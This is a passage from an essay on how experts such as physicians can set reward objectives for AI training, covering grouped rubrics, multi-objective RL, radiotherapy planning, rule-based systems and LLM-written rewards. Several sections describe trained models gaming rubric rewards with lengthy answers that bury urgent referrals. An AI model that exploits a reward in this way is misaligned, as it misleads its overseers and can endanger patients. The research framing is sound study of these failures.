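ProRubric, the proposed repair, sorts a long list of criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out danger or deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

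Suppose the fever rubric has one group for urgency, containing the child's age and the warning signs, and another for home care, containing fluids. The answer that lists warning signs and recommends fluids but never asks the child's age now scores 0.2 instead of 0.5, and more advice about fluids cannot make up for the missing question.

The researchers compared this repair with several others in medicine, averaging three training runs for each.

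| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups with rewritten criteria and failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

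Changing how the marks combine helped even when every criterion kept the same wording, so incomplete criteria cannot be the whole explanation. Giving critical criteria more weight did not help, although an engineer would probably try that first. The full repair recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of the rest. Points still add up across groups, and ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

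Grouping criteria removes some of the training signal, as the formula for lost signals predicts. An answer that includes a question about age but omits the warning signs now earns nothing for urgency, the same as an answer that includes neither. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled groups of answers. An engineer therefore has to choose between a fine-grained reward that the model can exploit and a coarse one that it often can't learn from.

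Neither study trained on criteria that experts had written. Both took their medical rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models, and in ProRubric a language model also grouped the criteria. Physicians who wrote and grouped their own criteria might leave fewer gaps. No physician graded the trained models' answers either. The appropriateness scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and other judges can disagree with it. When two judges compared scientific answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured the untrained model over the one trained on summed criteria in 1% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90%. In medicine both favoured the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of decided pairs respectively.

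How hard the system optimises also matters. The researchers trained another model to imitate a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, and the model's appropriateness rose to 66.3. Those answers may have been better than anything the small model could write, but choosing the best of six also gives far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of rounds of training do.

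A physician who wrote the fever rubric in advance would have had little reason to forbid burying the referral, because the untrained model's answers were only a quarter as long as the trained model's. People often discover their criteria while grading, so an engineer could show her the highest-scoring answers during training and let her add missing criteria. She would have to see those answers early, because in a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

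## Letting experts set or choose the objective themselves

When a physician writes a rubric, the engineer still decides how to combine its criteria. Other methods let the expert make more of that decision. She can choose among several trained systems, write the rules herself, or tell a language model what she wants and have it write the reward. With the same aim, GEMS lets chemists edit a scoring function during the search.

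### Four objections to a single reward

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The government wants electricity, water for farmers and protection from floods. The paper gives four main objections to letting an engineer combine these aims into one reward and tune its weights by trial and error.

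- *The search is half blind.* The engineer tries only some of the possible weights and stops at an acceptable policy, which may be far from the best one. In one project, a single reward taught a controller to engage a wet clutch acceptably fast and smoothly. A later study compared several ways of trading off the two aims and found better controllers.
- *The wrong person decides.* An engineer who raises the weight on electricity is guessing how the policy will change, since doubling the weight need not double the output. The engineer is also guessing how much flooding the government would accept in return.
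- *One number explains little.* If a robot breaks a vase, it helps nobody to learn that swerving would have lowered the expected reward by 3.451. It would help to know that swerving raised the risk of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then say that the estimate was wrong, or that the dog would not have minded.
- *Some preferences do not fit a weighted sum.* No choice of weights can then produce the policy that the decision maker wants.

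Preferences also change, and an engineer who has built one reward into a system must then retrain or update it.

The second objection fits what happened at Weave, where developers chose the finance department's objective because nobody with more authority had. The third is weaker, because an engineer can train on a weighted sum and still record each feature separately, and the fourth follows from arithmetic.

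### An outcome that no weights select

Suppose a physician can choose among three treatments. Each has a score from 0 to 10 for relieving symptoms and another for avoiding side effects: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). An engineer gives symptom relief a weight of w and side effects a weight of 1 − w. The totals are

10w, 10(1 − w) and 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

If w is 0.5, the first two treatments score 5 each, and at any other w, one of them scores more than 5. The third always scores 4, so it never ranks first. Yet a physician who insists on at least 3 for both would accept only the third.

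No other treatment is at least as good as (4, 4) on both scores, so it belongs to the *Pareto front*, the options that nobody can improve on in one respect without losing in another. Maximising a weighted sum can find only the part of the front that bulges outwards. (4, 4) lies in a hollow between the two extremes, so no choice of weights selects it, whereas a treatment with scores of (6, 6) would win at equal weights. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) point out that if someone has a minimum requirement on each objective, a weighted sum is the wrong model of their preferences.

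Tossing a coin between the two extreme treatments gives an average result of (5, 5). Whether that helps depends on whether the expert cares about the average or about each individual result. A dirty day and a clean day can cancel out if a regulator limits a power plant's emissions over a whole year, but not if it fines the plant for each day above the limit. Each patient receives only one treatment, so the coin toss would leave every patient with a 0 on one of the two measures. Patients would probably also object to a doctor choosing their medicine at random.

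The engineer could instead add a large bonus for reaching 3 on both scores. But the physician would have to know her minimum in advance, and she may not know it until she sees what is possible. The bonus also depends on the final totals, while many training methods rely on adding up rewards step by step.

### Choosing among finished policies

Hayes and colleagues propose keeping the objectives separate, computing a set of policies that might each be best for somebody, and letting the decision maker choose. The engineer decides which set to compute based on what is already known about the decision maker's preferences. If a weighted sum describes those preferences but the weights are unknown, the convex part of the Pareto front is enough. If the decision maker may have minimum requirements and rejects policies that choose at random, the engineer needs the concave parts too.

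A government official could choose from a table of five reservoir policies that lists the expected electricity output, crop losses and floods for each. For a larger set, software can show her pairs of policies and learn her preferences from her choices. Each choice is still binary, but she sees the expected consequences of both policies when she makes it.

The number of policies can grow quickly with the number of objectives. An engineer who tries every set of weights in steps of 0.1 needs 66 training runs for three objectives and 1,001 for five. That many runs is feasible for a small simulation but not for a large language model.

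Radiotherapy avoids much of this burden. If a hospital gives a patient half of one radiation plan and half of another, each point in the body receives the average of the two plans' doses, so software can compute a few dozen plans and blend them. A *dosimetrist*, whose role is much like the AI engineer's, turns the physician's written prescription into a plan and settles many conflicts between treating the tumour and sparing healthy organs before the physician sees the result.

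In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), physicians settled these conflicts themselves for 22 past patients. Each objective had a slider, with an average of nine for prostate cases and 15 for brain tumours. When a physician moved one to protect the rectum, the screen immediately showed how the dose changed elsewhere. Two weeks later, the physicians compared their own plans with the dosimetrists' without knowing which was which. A second physician also judged the prostate plans.

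| Who compared the plans | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, same physician | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, same physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The differences are not statistically significant, but they don't suggest that removing the intermediary improved the plans. Müller and colleagues suggest that experienced dosimetrists who work closely with physicians already know what the physicians want. The physicians had hardly any training with the sliders. In one brain case, the physician exceeded a strict limit on the dose to the brainstem to treat the tumour more fully, which a dosimetrist would not usually do. In the blind comparison, the same physician preferred neither plan and wanted one in between.

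The clearer benefit was time. Müller and colleagues estimate that planners saved about 45 minutes per brain case because they no longer had to navigate and revise plans. Physicians spent about 15 minutes on each brain case instead of 20 to 25. For prostate cases, their time stayed at about seven minutes once they had some practice. The figures for conventional planning come from staff interviews, not measurements. In a later study of stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* (2024), multicriteria planning took a median of 37 minutes of active work, compared with 91 for conventional planning.

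Choosing well is a separate skill from domain expertise. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* (2018) reports that navigation is demanding for physicians who have little experience with it, and that results vary between physicians. *Advantages and limitations of navigation-based multicriteria optimization* (2025) concludes that it "remains to be seen" whether giving the oncologist a more active role leads to better decisions for individual patients.

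### Correcting a program one case at a time

Experts can also write the rules. MYCIN, a Stanford expert system from the 1970s, identified likely causes of an infection and recommended antibiotics. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let a physician correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer.

In a session from December 1975, MYCIN had missed two bacteria and wrongly flagged a third, *Pseudomonas*, as possible. TEIRESIAS asked the expert about each rule MYCIN had used. One had pointed to *Pseudomonas* partly because MYCIN had not established which family the organism belonged to. The expert found no fault with the existing rules, so one had to be missing. TEIRESIAS then asked for a rule that would identify the organism's family in this patient. Davis contrasts this with the much harder question of what general knowledge about patients a program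 should contain.

The expert typed two conditions: the patient had a bloodstream infection, and the sample came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. TEIRESIAS interpreted the sentences word by word and produced four conditions, including one that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The expert saw the mistake because TEIRESIAS also translated its code back into English for his approval. While fixing it, he deleted the wrong condition and had to restore it. TEIRESIAS then suggested adding where the organism entered the body, which similar rules usually include, and he agreed. When MYCIN ran the case again, all three errors were gone.

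This example shows how the program worked, but not how well physicians could use it. Davis had created the error by deleting an existing rule, so he knew a good correction existed. The expert appears in the log as "Dr. Davis", which suggests that Davis, who wrote the program, played the expert himself. The final test also covered only one patient, and a rule that fixes one case can make another worse.

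*Ripple-down rules* guard against this. Compton and Jansen proposed them in 1988 after maintaining an expert system for thyroid tests. Suppose a program has the rule "if a child has a fever and is drinking, advise rest and fluids". It correctly gives this advice for a six-year-old with a temperature of 38.5°C, but then gives the same advice for a two-month-old with the same temperature.

1. The physician rejects the advice and enters the right conclusion: see a doctor at once.
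2. She names a feature of the baby's case that justifies the new conclusion.
3. The program checks her condition against earlier cases that the old rule handled correctly. "Temperature above 38" also fits the six-year-old, so she has to choose something else. "Younger than three months" fits only the baby.
4. The program files the new rule as an exception to the old one and stores the baby's case for future checks.

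The exception applies only where the old rule would have applied, so it cannot change the advice on rashes or coughs. But she may have to enter the same knowledge in several places.

Compton and Jansen believed that experts partly make up their explanations to justify a conclusion in a particular context, much as Nisbett and Wilson had argued. With ripple-down rules, a physician therefore only has to say how one case differs from another, without giving a complete theory of fever.

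Pathology laboratories used the method for routine work. The PEIRS system added comments to chemical pathology reports. A staff pathologist created over 950 rules for it in nine months, about five per working day, alongside normal duties and without programming. Reports that needed several comments caused trouble because they required duplicate rules.

Commercial systems later worked on a much larger scale. Beamtree's *White Paper Auto Validation RippleDown BMT* (2023) describes 12 laboratories that used 185 sets of rules to process 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011. The laboratories sent out 85.4% of the reports without a manual check. Beamtree sells the software, and the figure measures how much the laboratories relied on it, not how often it was right. But they probably would not have relied on the rules this much if they had distrusted them. In *Experience with long-term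 knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues (2011) used a vendor's logs to show that experts kept adding rules for years, and that adding one took little time however large or old the collection was.

This is the best evidence that specialists can maintain a system's rules themselves, but the task suits them because a laboratory report consists of measurements with agreed names. "Falsely reassuring" is harder to express in such terms than "younger than three months".

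### Language models that write the reward

A language model can accept "falsely reassuring" as an instruction and can also write code. *Eureka* (2023) was an early demonstration that models can write good reward functions. GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them after seeing how each function's components had behaved during training. These rewards equalled or beat human-written ones on every task in one standard collection and on 15 of 20 dexterity tasks in another. Many of the successful rewards had little in common with the human-written ones.

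But this search also needed a measure of success for each task. A physician who wants a model to give false reassurance less often has no such measure, and the main difficulty is creating one.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), language models discuss the task and propose features for the reward, and a computer then fits the reward to preference labels. The resulting rewards were much closer to the true ones than those that a language model wrote directly from the same description. The combination is sensible because words can introduce a feature that the engineer forgot, such as asking for the child's age, and comparisons can show how much it matters. However, the labels came from the true reward or from a language model, so the method has not been tested with an inconsistent expert.

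Radiotherapy researchers have started to use language models in place of human planners. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes a test in which models received an explanation of how human planners reason, along with five example cases, then adjusted the planning objectives round by round. For two of the models, the doses to healthy organs mostly did not differ significantly from those in manual plans. A small study can easily miss a difference, so this result does not prove that the plans were equally good.

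*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a system in which a physician types an instruction, such as to spare a certain organ. One model handles the conversation, another evaluates the plan, and a third works out the changes. The researchers argue that a test of such a system must also count harm to objectives the physician did not mention. If she asks for less radiation to the salivary glands, the easiest way to comply may be to give the tumour less too, which a dosimetrist would know she did not mean.

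Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, go further by having language models examine the results of a search, propose new objectives and write scoring functions for them. They do this because scientists' stated objectives may be poor stand-ins for what the scientists want. They applied the method to the design of antibiotics and materials, among other things. The models could add a forgotten criterion faster than a busy chemist would, but a model, rather than the chemist or an engineer, may then decide what the search is for.

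### Experts who draft a chatbot's rules

AI companies increasingly write rules for their models in ordinary language, so a specialist can in principle draft them directly. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, first observed this in practice. Over 15 weeks in early 2024, nine mental health experts took part in 19 workshops with OpenAI and outside researchers to write rules for answering users in distress. The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't see what effect a rule had. One warned that a rule that sounds good may have unexpected consequences. The experts also spent much of their time on exact wording, which they and the organisers thought others could have polished later.

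PolicyPad is a shared document with a chatbot beside it. The chatbot receives the current draft as an instruction, and each expert can test it privately on sample conversations. The group can also rewrite a bad answer together, and a second language model then suggests a rule that would produce answers more like the new one. This helps experts who can fix an answer but can't state the principle behind the correction.

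Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with ten mental health experts and 12 legal experts in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules with it and 25 minutes with a simpler editor that had the same chatbot but no built-in sample conversations or suggested rules. The researchers then checked which rules contained something not found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules or an earlier set of principles from legal experts.

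With PolicyPad, 40 of the rules written (51.9%) were new, compared with ten (18.2%) with the simpler editor. Several groups wanted the chatbot to collect essential facts first. One group of lawyers required it to learn the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer, much as the physician wants it to learn the child's age. Another proposed that it answer questions about what a user *can* do but refer those about what the user *should* do to a lawyer.

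New rules are not necessarily better. When groups rated the work of another group in their field, they found the rules from both editors equally important and agreed with them equally. Novelty was also hard to judge. A language model made the first selection, and initial agreement between the two people who made the final decision was only 0.41 (kappa).

Some of the new ideas may also have come from the language model. The experts accepted every rule it suggested, and one said the suggestions were useful even when they "weren't necessarily dead on". The experts also rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness. An engineer reading the finished document could not tell whether a therapist had insisted on a rule or three therapists had let it pass.

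Mental health experts disagreed about whether a chatbot should act like a therapist at all, and some lawyers doubted that their professional rules should apply to software. PolicyPad revealed these disagreements, but someone still has to settle them before a company can use the rules.

### Rules under pressure from an optimiser

The pathologists' rules had an advantage over rules for training because blood samples do not change in response to the rules, whereas training changes a model's answers until they score well. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes tests, rubrics and reward models as "proxies for intent, never the intent itself", and warns that optimisation widens the gap between the proxies and the intent.

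If the physician writes "ask for the child's age before giving advice", training might produce a model that asks even when the parent has already given the age, or that asks a parent whose child is having a seizure without mentioning an ambulance. PolicyPad might not reveal this, because its chatbot received the rules as instructions and was not trained to score well on them. Adding an exception for seizures would fix that case, but the model could learn to exploit another gap in the next round of training.

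Choosing among finished policies offers better protection, because the expert judges the results of optimisation instead of having to predict them. But she can choose only among the options the software offers, and she may notice only the consequences it displays. Müller and colleagues found that physicians could not always express what they wanted with one slider per organ. Lowering the dose at one troublesome spot might also lower it elsewhere in the same organ. An expert who looks only at scores for tone and completeness could choose a chatbot that never asks for a child's age.

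### A model in the engineer's place

When a language model turns an expert's description into code, it replaces the engineer as the intermediary, and it may fill gaps in the description with what most people would want. An engineer does this too, but may notice the expert's hesitation or remember an earlier argument about the same rule. A model is faster, so the expert can change a sentence in her description and see the effect within seconds. The experts who worked on the teaching chatbot's criteria wanted to do this but couldn't.

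Translating the code back into English, as TEIRESIAS did, would help her catch misreadings. TEIRESIAS generated its English from the stored rule with fixed templates, so the expert approved the same rule that MYCIN would use. But a language model's description of its own code may not match the code, because it may describe the intended rule instead. A safer check is to run the code on a few answers whose ranking she already knows. If the reward ranks a calm answer with no question about the child's age above an answer that includes one, she can see the error without reading any code.

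The expert may also misunderstand the tool, as two of the three chemists in Nahal and colleagues' study did, and without an engineer there may be nobody to notice. Practice helps with some of this. The physicians in Müller and colleagues' study took 13 minutes per prostate plan in the first half of the study and seven in the second.

All of these methods still need engineers. Davis assumed that somebody had already built and debugged the part of MYCIN that applied the rules. In Müller and colleagues' study, specialists had chosen the beam angles and defined the objectives before a physician used the sliders. The organisers of the PolicyPad sessions picked the sample conversations, which influenced what the experts wrote rules about. For a chatbot, engineers would still have to make each objective measurable, decide which policies to train, and look for answers that satisfy a rule in a way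 its author would reject. They would also have to show those answers to the physician, because she can't correct failures she hasn't seen.
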